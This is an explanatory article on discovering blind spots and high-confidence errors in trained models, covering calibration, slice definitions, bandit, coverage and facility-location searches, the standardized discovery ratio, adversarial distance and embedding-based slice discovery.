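# Discovering unknown unknowns and systematic blind spots in learned models

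## What a blind spot is, and who does not know about it

Blind spot discovery is the search for kinds of input on which a trained machine-learning model fails much more often than its average performance suggests. Much of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for a chest X-ray. Developers train a classifier on examples with known labels and then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on examples held back from training. A classifier can do well on that test and still fail on almost every input in some small, recognisable group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) and *GH-ESD* (2025), which each propose a method for finding such groups, both note that modern models still fail systematically on particular groups of inputs.

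*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is trained on images of only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the animals perfectly in these images, so the classifier may learn to rely only on colour and ignore other useful features, such as nose shape and whiskers. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

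### The basic terms

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies the label. In a neural network, it is usually the largest of the final layer's scores, which add up to one. If the model labels the photograph of the white dog "cat" with confidence 0.97, the photograph is an unknown unknown, meaning an input on which the model is highly confident and wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues take the term from the Beat the Machine study and contrast it with a known unknown, an input that the model gets wrong with low confidence. Developers can catch known unknowns by sending every low-confidence case to a person, but this would miss the white dog because the model's confidence is high.

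Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the predictions that a calibrated model makes at 0.9 confidence, 90% are right. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Researchers measure how far a model is from perfect calibration by sorting its predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had been getting worse even as networks made fewer errors. It recommended temperature scaling, which takes little compute and rescales the network's scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling changes the confidence but not which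 class scores highest, so the model still classifies the white dog as a cat.

Good calibration does not rule out blind spots. If a model is calibrated, 100 of every 1,000 predictions it makes at 0.9 confidence will be wrong, but they can be any 100. If they are all white dogs, and the other 900 images are black dogs and cats, the model is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level and wrong about every white dog. For this reason, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated all its classifiers before looking for confident errors, so that the errors could not be explained by inflated confidence scores.

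Results from 2026 show the same thing in much stronger models. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell real portraits from generated ones. The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Yet it caught 93.9% of the 66 portraits made with Google's Imagen 3 and only 80.3% of the 66 made with ChatGPT-4o, a difference of nine images. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. They often found overconfidence on some kinds of question and underconfidence on others, which can cancel out in the overall figure, though some models were off by much the same amount everywhere.

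Other recent models are not well calibrated even on average. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether a text contained a given kind of error. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. In spotting claims that a supplied source document did not support, the smaller GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

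A slice is a subset of data whose members share a property. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives photographs of vintage cars as an example. A blind spot is a slice on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest of the data. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) writes this as p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ), where f is the model, D the whole dataset, Ψ the slice, D∖Ψ the rest of the dataset and p a measure of performance such as accuracy. Researchers choose how large the gap must be, and *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) required ten points of accuracy in its experiments.

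Both definitions also require the group to be coherent, meaning that its members share one property that a person can name. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because anyone could group all the misclassified images and report an accuracy of zero, while learning nothing about the next image. A group such as "white dogs" is informative because it predicts failures on new photographs.

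An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for an input. Similar inputs get similar lists, so a program can treat photographs as points in space and look for places where errors cluster. An oracle is a source of correct labels, usually a person, that can answer only a limited number of questions. Someone has to look at the white dog and label it "dog", and that person's time is the main limit on the search.

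### Unknown to the model, unknown to the engineers

The word "unknown" covers two conditions. An error is, in shorthand, unknown to the model when the confidence score gives no warning of it. An error is unknown to the engineers when it depends on an unlisted factor, meaning a property of inputs that affects failure but that no engineer had listed as something to vary or record. Either condition can hold without the other, as the white dog example shows.

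| | Coat colour is on the engineers' list | Coat colour is an unlisted factor |
|---|---|---|
| **"Cat" at 0.97 confidence** | Unknown to the model only. The engineers compute accuracy by coat colour and see the failure at once, although the scores give no sign of it. | Unknown to both. No score flags the image, and no column in the records separates white dogs from black ones. |
| **"Cat" at 0.55 confidence** | Unknown to neither. The image goes to a person for review, and the records show why it was difficult. | Unknown to the engineers only. The image goes to a person for review, but someone still has to notice that the doubtful dogs are all white. |

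Published work uses "unknown unknown" for both conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues mean the confident error. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, mean a problem that no engineer has specified, as opposed to a specified problem whose triggering input has not been found. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 also has a category based on what people know, unknown unsafe scenarios, which become known once someone finds them. Keeping "unknown unknown" for the confident error and using "unlisted factor" for a gap in the engineers' list avoids confusion.

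The list matters because developers usually look for weak spots by breaking down accuracy by whatever the records contain, such as age, sex, hospital or camera type. Plumb and colleagues point out that collecting useful records of this kind requires developers to anticipate every relevant type of error. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, make the same objection to having an expert write out the subclasses in advance. They argue that the result can be no better than the expert's understanding, and that a new treatment or disease can make it obsolete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes a mismatch between the failures that matter in the clinic and the records that developers have.

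In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) measured how the signal in each image divides between coarse and fine detail, and grouped the images by that profile alone. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and class mix, in some comparisons nearly twice as much. Hospital records have no entry for this property, but it had already occurred to the researchers, who decided beforehand to look at the frequency spectrum.

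### Why a fixed list of test conditions cannot reveal an unlisted factor

Engineers who test a system in simulation usually begin with a scenario parameterization, a list of quantities to vary and the range of each. For example, a simulator for a pedestrian detector might vary only rain, sun angle, and the pedestrian's speed and distance from the car. The detector in this example fails on people pushing bicycles.

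Testing ten values for each of the four quantities takes 10,000 runs, and testing a hundred values for each takes 100 million. None of these runs contains a bicycle, because every simulated pedestrian walks with empty hands. The detector's success also depends on a fifth factor, what the pedestrian has in hand, and the simulator never varies it. Finer steps along the other four therefore add runs without ever producing the failure. Choosing the runs more cleverly does not help either. Wehbe and Bak's sampling algorithms find rare behaviours in far fewer runs than random sampling does, in some cases more than a hundred times fewer, but they treat a simulator as a function of n input variables, each between a lower and an upper limit, so they can only find behaviours that those variables produce.

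Dense sampling may reveal an unexpected failure caused by a combination of listed factors, such as one that occurs only in light rain with the sun low on the horizon. But to produce the bicycle failure, an engineer would have to add bicycles to the simulator, and an engineer who thinks of that has already listed the factor. The only exception is a simulator that varies more than the listed factors, for instance by drawing its pedestrians from a library of figures that happens to include a few with bicycles.

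Recordings from real streets differ because a camera captures a bicycle whether or not anyone has made a column for it. This is why the methods for discovering blind spots mostly work on raw images, sound or text. To find this blind spot, they still need the car to have passed someone pushing a bicycle, and the features that describe each frame must register the bicycle in some form. Lakkaraju and colleagues state the second condition as an assumption of their method, and say that no algorithm will do better than blind search if the available features cannot characterise the errors.

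### Where blind spots come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported cases and found three common causes: rare subgroups, misleading correlations and wrong labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues add a fourth, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use.

A rare subgroup has little influence on training. If five dogs in ten thousand are white, a classifier can get all five wrong with almost no effect on its training score. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of one uncommon type and 90.0% of those that were hard to see.

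Colour in the cat-and-dog data is a misleading correlation, because it goes with the label in the training images but has nothing to do with being a dog. In the best-known medical case, the misleading feature is a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The drain shows up on X-rays, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set had one. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. Those without drains are the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

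Labels can be wrong in just one subgroup, for example if hurried annotators mark most white puppies as cats. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of annotators from one country labeling another country's street signs. In a set of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the original labels marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A model trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 overall.

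The last cause is a shift between training and use. The world may change over time, the model may be moved to a new place, or the definition of the task may change. For example, a classifier that worked well in a town of black dogs may be used where white dogs are common. Confidence scores also become less trustworthy under such shifts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse.

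### Why average accuracy hides them

An average weights each group by its size. Suppose a blind spot makes up 2% of inputs and the model is right on 40% of them, while it is right on 97% of the rest. Overall accuracy is

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9586,

or about 96%. Without the blind spot it would have been 97%. On a test set of 1,000 images the difference is about the size of ordinary sampling error, and only some 20 of those images belong to the blind spot at all. Yet the same 2% of inputs produce 29% of all the errors, which is why a search that starts from the errors has a chance where the average does not.

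Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and hide a problem, even when the groups are large. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited a score for selecting patients for extra care, using synthetic data released from an earlier study of it. They could not detect any overall error, but when they divided the data into sets of similar patients, they found that the score underestimated illness in the sickest third and overestimated it in everyone else.

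### The order of the work

Finding a blind spot roughly follows a series of steps, though few studies cover all of them. Investigators first search unlabelled inputs for confident errors and use an oracle to confirm each one. Suppose they find forty white dogs that the classifier labelled as cats. They must then decide how to compare the dogs, which will look alike under an embedding that captures coat colour but may look unrelated under one that doesn't. Next they group the failures and describe each group in words, such as "white dogs".

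With the description, an engineer can search beyond the collected data by finding or generating new photographs of white dogs. The description also has to be checked, because forty failures that look alike may be a coincidence, or the true weakness may be snow in the background. Even after confirming the problem with white dogs, the engineer cannot tell from those photographs whether hairless cats are another blind spot, so the remaining task is to estimate what the search missed.

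## Searching unlabelled data for confident errors

Suppose a company buys the cat-and-dog classifier and wants to know where it fails before relying on it. The company has thousands of its own unlabelled photographs. It can run the classifier on all of them to get a predicted label and confidence for each, but it can't see the training data or the inside of the network, so the classifier is a black box. The company can pay someone to label only a few hundred photographs, so it has to choose which ones.

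Labelling photographs at random is wasteful because confident errors are rare. Labelling those on which the model is least confident finds many errors, but most are known unknowns. Earlier work relied on people to find confident errors, for example by paying them for each failure they submitted. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for choosing what to label when searching for these errors.

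### The task and its score

The user names a critical class, meaning a label for which mistakes are serious, and a confidence threshold. The algorithm searches only the inputs that the model gave that label with confidence above the threshold. For the white dogs, the critical class is "cat", so the algorithm searches everything the classifier confidently labelled a cat. It can ask the oracle for B true labels, one at a time, and use each answer to choose the next input.

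A utility function puts a number on what the search achieves. For the input x queried at step t, Lakkaraju and colleagues use

u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x)

where o(x) is the oracle's label and c is the critical class. The first term is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost of labelling lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much it matters. In their experiments γ was 0.2 and every image cost 1, so a white dog earned 0.8 and a real cat lost 0.2. For text, the cost rose with the number of words the oracle had to read. The aim is the highest total over the B queries.

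### Dividing the pool

The algorithm first divides the pool into partitions, groups of inputs with similar features and similar model confidence. The model probably handled the inputs in a partition in much the same way, so if it got one wrong, it may have got the others wrong too.

Each partition starts as a pattern, a short condition on the features such as "contains the word *plot* and lacks the word *dull*". A standard program for finding frequent combinations generates the candidate patterns. Each pattern has a weight, which increases with the length of the condition and with the distance between the pattern's members in features and confidence. The weight decreases as the members get farther from other patterns. A low weight therefore means a tight, distinct group with a short description.

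The algorithm then has to find a set of patterns that covers every input in the pool at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the pattern covering the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight. The total weight is at most about ln N times the lowest possible, where N is the number of inputs. This bound is loose, since ln N is about 8.5 for a pool of 5,000 inputs.

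### Choosing where to look next

At each step the algorithm picks a partition and draws an input from it at random. A partition that has already produced errors is a good bet, but one with few queries so far might be better. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm queries every partition once and from then on picks the partition i with the highest value of

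ū(i) + √(2 log n / n(i))

Here ū(i) is the average utility from partition i so far, n(i) is the number of queries made there, and n is the total number of queries over all partitions. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for partitions with few queries.

A partition differs from a slot machine in that it runs out. Every query removes an input and changes the share of errors among the rest, so an old observation is a poorer guide to what remains. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give an observation made at step j the following weight at a later step t:

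weight = (inputs left in the partition at step t) / (inputs left at step j)

If a partition of 20 inputs had 15 left when the oracle found an error and has 10 left now, that observation has weight 10/15, or about 0.67, in both the average utility and the count n(i). An observation keeps a weight of 1 until the algorithm returns to the partition. (The paper's sentence introducing the formula inverts the ratio, which would make old observations count for more as a partition empties.) This rule needs no tuning, unlike earlier bandit algorithms for changing rewards, which discount old observations by a fixed factor that the user has to tune.

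### The 2016 experiments

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative
- 10,000 sentences about films, subjective or objective
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with training on electronics and testing on books
- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in training

For both sets of sentences, the researchers removed subgroups from the training data to create blind spots. They set the confidence threshold at 0.65, which is low for "high confidence" when chance is 0.5, and let the search query 20% of the pool.

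They first used entropy, which is lower when errors are more concentrated, to check whether errors gathered in a few partitions. The entropy was 32 to 37% lower than for random partitions of the same number and sizes. If the errors had been spread evenly, the bandit could have done no better than picking partitions at random.

They scored each bandit algorithm by its regret, the gap between its total utility and that of a policy that always picks the partition with the highest expected utility. Their algorithm had the lowest regret on three datasets, but a tuned version of an older algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, their whole method also beat querying the images least similar to the training data, an approach that, unlike theirs, needs access to that data. One partition held white chihuahuas, another white cats and another brown dogs. The algorithm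 soon shifted away from the white cats, which had been in the training data, and queried the chihuahuas until none were left.

### What the method assumes

The method works only if errors concentrate in certain regions of the feature space. In three of the four datasets, the researchers ensured this by removing a subgroup from the training data. The experiments therefore show that the search can exploit such concentration, but not how often it occurs naturally.

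The more demanding assumption is that the available features can characterise the errors. They need not be the features the model uses, but something in them has to separate white dogs from cats. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives a made-up example of what happens when the features can't characterise the errors. A model predicts from activity logs whether students will pass a maths course. Most of the students in its training data already knew the subject, so it learned that people who spend little time on the videos tend to pass. When one student watches little because he is struggling, the model confidently predicts that he will pass, but he fails.

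The error came from the student's prior knowledge, which the logs don't record. Any partition that contains him will also contain well-prepared students with the same viewing habits, so learning that the model was wrong about him does little to help find others like him. With features like these, no search can do better than random sampling.

### Paying for variety

Their utility function gives every error the same value. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the tenth white chihuahua then counts as much as the first brown dog. Five errors clustered together also count as much as five that show the extent of a blind spot, and an error on a highly unusual input counts as much as one in a region full of ordinary inputs. The bandit makes this worse by searching again where it has already found errors, and in their own test it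 returned several near-identical cats.

They propose to reward coverage instead:

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every input x in the pool, c(x) is the model's confidence on x, and the maximum is over the errors q found so far. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose the pool has three white dogs and three brown dogs, all labelled "cat" at confidence 0.9, with similarity 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. The first white dog found adds 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 2.52 to the sum. A second white dog adds only 0.09, because it raises only its own similarity, from 0.9 to 1. A brown dog would add another 2.52.

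If the errors were known in advance, a greedy search on this utility would come within a constant factor of the best possible score. In practice the errors are unknown, so the guarantee no longer holds. Bansal and Weld start from the model's confidence and update the estimated error rate of each cluster of inputs after every answer. At each step they query the input with the highest expected gain.

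On Bansal and Weld's versions of the same four datasets, this search scored 24 to 46% higher on coverage than the bandit. On average, it reached 60.9% of the score of a greedy search that was given the location of every error. The bandit's loss is unsurprising because it was designed for a different goal, and they ran it on ordinary k-means clusters instead of the original partitions. It is more telling that the bandit also scored lower than simply querying the least confident inputs.

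### Errors that the confidence already predicts

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found that querying the least confident inputs also beat Bansal and Weld's search on all four datasets, as measured by Bansal and Weld's own utility. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite, but Maurer and Bennette's comparison is more reliable because they repeated each search on 1,000 random samples of the published test data.

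They trace the result to the formula, which uses the confidence of the inputs that an error covers and gives no special weight to the confidence of the error itself. An error with confidence 0.66 surrounded by inputs at 0.95 therefore scores about as well as an error at 0.95 in the same place, and errors at 0.66 are much easier to find.

Their deeper objection also applies to the bandit. A calibrated model is wrong on 34 of every 100 predictions it makes with 0.66 confidence, so finding 34 errors in 100 such queries shows only that the confidence scores are accurate. Errors are informative when there are more of them than the scores predict.

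The utility that Maurer and Bennette propose comes from the problem of where to open warehouses so that every customer has one nearby:

W = Σ log(1 / (1 − c(q))) − average distance from each input to the nearest error found

The sum runs over the errors q. At confidence c, a calibrated model makes one error in every 1/(1 − c) predictions, so an error at 0.9 takes about 10 queries to find and one at 0.99 takes about 100. Taking natural logarithms gives rewards of 2.3 and 4.6, which keeps the search from using all its queries on extremely rare errors. The distance term favours errors that are spread out. The search estimates where errors are likely using a logistic regression on the features and the confidence, which it refits to the oracle's answers after every query.

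### The standardized discovery ratio

Searches that pursue different utilities need a common yardstick. Maurer and Bennette adapted one from medicine, where the standardized mortality ratio compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number that their initial risk would predict. The standardized discovery ratio is

SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence), summed over the queried inputs.

For example, 200 queries at a mean confidence of 90% should yield 20 errors, so a search that finds 50 has a ratio of observed to expected errors of 2.5. The ratio is noisy when the budget is small. With 20 queries at 90% confidence, the expected number of errors is 2, but a random sample from a calibrated model would contain 4 or more about 13% of the time, giving a ratio of at least 2.

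Maurer and Bennette found little difference between the searches on either set of film sentences, where the models were overconfident mainly just above the threshold. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, the models were overconfident at higher confidence levels, and the facility-locations search usually did best. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

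*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* proves that if a random sample has an expected ratio above 1, the model is overconfident at some confidence level. The proof does not cover directed searches, which do not sample at random. For example, the calibrated classifier from the previous section made 1,000 predictions at 0.9, and all 100 errors were on white dogs. A random 100 of those predictions would contain about 10 errors, for a ratio of 1. A search that selected only the white dogs would find 100 errors where the scores predict 10, for a ratio of 10. A high ratio from a directed search is therefore good evidence of a blind spot if a random sample gives a ratio near 1. If both ratios are high, the model may be overconfident everywhere.

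### Adversarial distance

The same 2020 paper offers a way to find such errors without first learning from the oracle's answers. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly until the model gives it a different label. Some images need a much smaller change than others with the same confidence, and these are the ones worth checking. The search goes as follows:

1. Run an attack on every image in the pool and record the average change per pixel that was enough to flip the label.
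2. Fit a smooth curve that gives the typical change at each level of confidence.
3. Subtract the typical change from the actual one. The result is the image's adversarial distance.
4. Send the oracle the images with the lowest distances.

A white dog's light fur pushes the classifier towards "cat", but its dark nose is evidence for "dog", so a small change may be enough to flip the prediction. The classifier should not have assigned high confidence to an image with such conflicting evidence.

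In the 2020 experiments, the researchers gave each search 50 queries on the calibrated classifiers and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On cat and dog photographs, with black cats missing from training, the adversarial search found four times the expected number of errors after 20 queries and more than twice the expected number after 50. The bandit, the coverage search, random choice and lowest confidence all stayed close to the expected number. The first six errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the bias in the training data. On faces, with colour images for training and grey ones for testing, the other searches also found nearly twice the expected number of errors, because the model was overconfident in general.

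All five searches, including the bandit, spread their queries about equally widely, which weakens Bansal and Weld's worry about repeated errors. But the spread was measured on a compressed version of the raw pixels. Images of two white dogs in different poses can be far apart on that measure, so a wide spread does not guarantee different kinds of error.

Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, extended adversarial distance to any numerical data. They train a neural network to imitate the black box and use it to work out which way to push each input. This requires many calls to the black box (50,000 in their experiments) but no extra labels. In a test on speech sounds, their search quickly reached a ratio near 2. The facility-locations search started slowly because it needs an error to learn from, but it eventually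 caught up. They suggest using adversarial distance to find the first few errors, then switching to a model that learns from them.

### Language models

Most of these methods rely on an informative confidence score, which language models often lack. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of an on-device Apple model, found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%, with almost no difference between right and wrong answers. The AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer looks less certain than a right one, was 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on maths problems, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A confidence threshold of 0.65 would filter out almost nothing from such a model. The discovery ratio would also be of little use, since even 100 random queries with 20 errors would give a ratio of 20.

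A common substitute is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. With five samples, this clearly beat every signal taken from a single answer in that audit. It worked much less well in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), where the questions depended on a definition that the model did not have. Disagreement across ten answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash had an AUC of only 0.62, no better than the model's stated confidence. Repeating a question cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already found that some high-certainty errors recur across different settings.

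The other idea, searching near past failures, has carried over better. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that language models get wrong. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from each selected paragraph, and the paragraph supplied the answers, so no person had to label anything. When a model failed badly on a paragraph, the search removed that paragraph from the pool and moved on to others with similar embeddings. Eight models, most of them from 2024, got an average of 38% of the resulting questions wrong, compared with 30% for questions found by an earlier automatic method.

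Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 risky prompts to two small models, five times each, and looked for prompts that had produced no unsafe answer but would produce one in 150 further attempts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16% of the apparently safe prompts did. They then ranked these prompts with a model trained on the text and embeddings of other prompts, and in the top tenth the share was 41%. Ranking by similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed worked nearly as well. This is better evidence than the 2016 experiments that failures cluster, because nobody had removed a subgroup from the training data. But neither study singles out confident errors, since Song and colleagues count every wrong answer and Broadwater and Broadwater count every unsafe one.

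### Choosing what to reward

The choice of utility can change which of two searches ranks higher. Suppose one search makes 60 queries at a mean confidence of 0.68 and finds 20 errors, and another makes 60 queries at 0.95 and finds 12. The first ranks higher by number of errors found. But the confidence scores implied 19 errors for the first and 3 for the second, so the second ranks higher by discovery ratio, at about 4 against 1. The second also collects more of the facility-locations reward, roughly 36 against 23 before the distance term.

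Counting errors makes sense when each one causes separate harm and someone will correct it, as with fraudulent payments. The count is a poor measure for a company that wants to know where its classifier is unreliable. A search that rewards finding errors that are both surprising and spread across the data, such as the facility-locations search, is a better choice. Some of the labelling budget should go to a random sample, because without one nobody can tell a blind spot from general overconfidence.

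Rewarding surprise makes the search sensitive to wrong labels. If the model is 0.999 confident on each of ten inputs and the oracle mislabels one, the ratio jumps to 100. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a correct answer can be marked wrong. Automatic scoring had rejected "Hazell" because the answer key had "James Hazell", and correcting such cases raised one model's accuracy by four points and made it look much better calibrated. Getting a second opinion on the most surprising errors takes little extra work.

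None of the utilities so far depends on how much harm an error does. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, weight failures by harm for an airline-booking agent built on the 2024 model GPT-4o. A failure counts 1 if the agent was only looking something up and 5 if it was doing something irreversible. With 50 trials, their bandit collected 86% of the highest possible total, compared with 25% for testing every task equally. But the bandit earns the full reward each time the same task fails, so Bansal and Weld's objection applies to it too.

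Labels can also help sort known errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used 250 of the 12,504 available labels to predict which comments in a toxicity dataset belonged to a given slice, with 86% accuracy. This method helps once someone has an idea of the slice, but it does not find the first error.

These searches are unsuitable for estimating the average error rate, because they pick inputs that are likely to be errors. Active testing also chooses which inputs to label, but it does so to estimate the average accurately, as *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) sets out. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a smaller model can guide the choice, which makes active testing practical for large models. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment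 Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound a different quantity, the probability of failures that nobody has seen yet.

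## Choosing the features by which failures are compared

Suppose a classifier labels forty photographs of white dogs as cats, and a program groups these failures by similarity. The program compares the photographs by their features, the values that represent each photograph, so the groups depend on which features someone chooses. A white poodle on a lawn and a white terrier on a sofa are far apart if the features are breed and location, but close together if the only feature is coat colour.

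### Recorded attributes

The simplest features are the columns of a table. Checking accuracy one column at a time can miss a failure that depends on several columns at once. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, a program that searches combinations of column values. Each slice is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "sex = male and education = doctorate".

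One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, averaged 0.35 over 30,000 people. The loss was 0.44 for people with a bachelor's degree, 0.49 for those with a master's and 0.56 for the 400 or so with a doctorate. Slice Finder measures such gaps by their effect size:

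φ = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

The effect size expresses the gap in standard deviations, and for doctorates it was 0.33. The program starts with slices defined by a single condition and flags every slice that has an effect size above the user's threshold and passes a significance test. It then adds one condition to each unflagged slice and tests again. It never extends a flagged slice, because any part of that slice would be smaller and take longer to describe.

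The search is large because a conjunction can leave each column free or fix it to one of its values. With m columns of d values each, there are (d + 1)^m − 1 conjunctions, or about 60 million for ten columns of five values. Allowing at most three conditions reduces this to 16,175. *AutoSlicer* (2022) lets the user set such a cap, along with a minimum slice size.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder can hide the worst slices. If it flags "outdoors" for a moderate error rate, it never looks at "outdoors and at night", where the model may fail most of the time. Their program instead guarantees the K highest-scoring slices, where the score is

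α × (average error in the slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of rows, and α sets how much weight error gets relative to size. The whole dataset always scores 0. With α at 0.95, a slice of 500 photographs out of 10,000 with ten times the average error scores 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 19 = 7.6.

The program can skip most of the search because adding a condition can only remove rows. If "camera B and indoors" has too few photographs, so does every longer conjunction that contains it. The program also skips a conjunction if its score would be too low even in the best case, where the extra condition removed only correct predictions. On one dataset with 39 columns, only 209 of the 75.6 million single-condition slices were large enough to keep, and searching up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a computer cluster. In other datasets the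 columns were strongly correlated, so long conjunctions still matched many rows, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions.

Both programs can find combinations of features that nobody had thought of, but neither can add a column to the table. Suppose the cat-and-dog table lists breed, camera and location but not coat colour. The search might flag "breed = Samoyed" and "breed = West Highland terrier", and someone looking at the photographs could notice that both breeds are white. Without the breed column, the white dogs may be spread over cameras and locations in the same proportions as the black ones, so that no combination would have an unusually high error rate.

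### Image embeddings

An embedding of the photograph may capture coat colour even if no metadata column records it. The embedding can come from the classifier under test, using its activations, the numbers it computes just before the final scores. These take almost no extra computation to collect, and they reflect what the classifier relies on. A classifier that relies on coat colour will give all white dogs similar activations. However, a network may not keep distinctions that did not help it in training. If a hip-fracture model never learned to tell an uncommon type of fracture from the rest, its activations may not separate that type.

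Other embeddings come from networks separate from the model being studied. BiT, a general image embedding, comes from a network trained to recognise many kinds of object in a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP, a cross-modal embedding, is trained on images with their captions, so it favours the things people mention when they describe a picture.

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared these embeddings using the same grouping algorithm. Each test had a known error slice, and they measured precision-at-10, the share of a discovered group's ten strongest members that belong to the known slice. Some tests used simulated models, which produce errors at random but more often inside the slice. In those tests, CLIP reached 0.570, 9 points above BiT and 23 points above a network with random weights.

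With trained models, CLIP and BiT tied, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller when the error came from a correlation, which makes sense because a network that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains in its activations.

The trained models are closer to practice, but they may have blind spots besides the known one, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Simulated models avoid this problem but have no activations to compare. Neither test is therefore conclusive on its own. In both, an outside embedding did better than features that perform no better than chance, and in the trained models it also did better than the classifier's own activations for rare subgroups.

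Outside embeddings can also be specialised for one kind of data. On chest X-rays with simulated models, an embedding trained on X-rays and their written reports scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. On recordings of brain activity, a cross-modal embedding scored 0.697 and activations from a seizure classifier scored 0.532, though their confidence intervals just overlapped. Training a cross-modal embedding requires many inputs with matching text.

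In 2026, *CB-SLICE* provided weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It tested several discovery methods on ordinary networks and four image datasets. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, uses CLIP and scored 6 to 19 points higher than GEORGE, which uses the network's own activations. The difference was statistically clear on only two of the datasets, and it may not come entirely from the features, because the two methods also group inputs differently.

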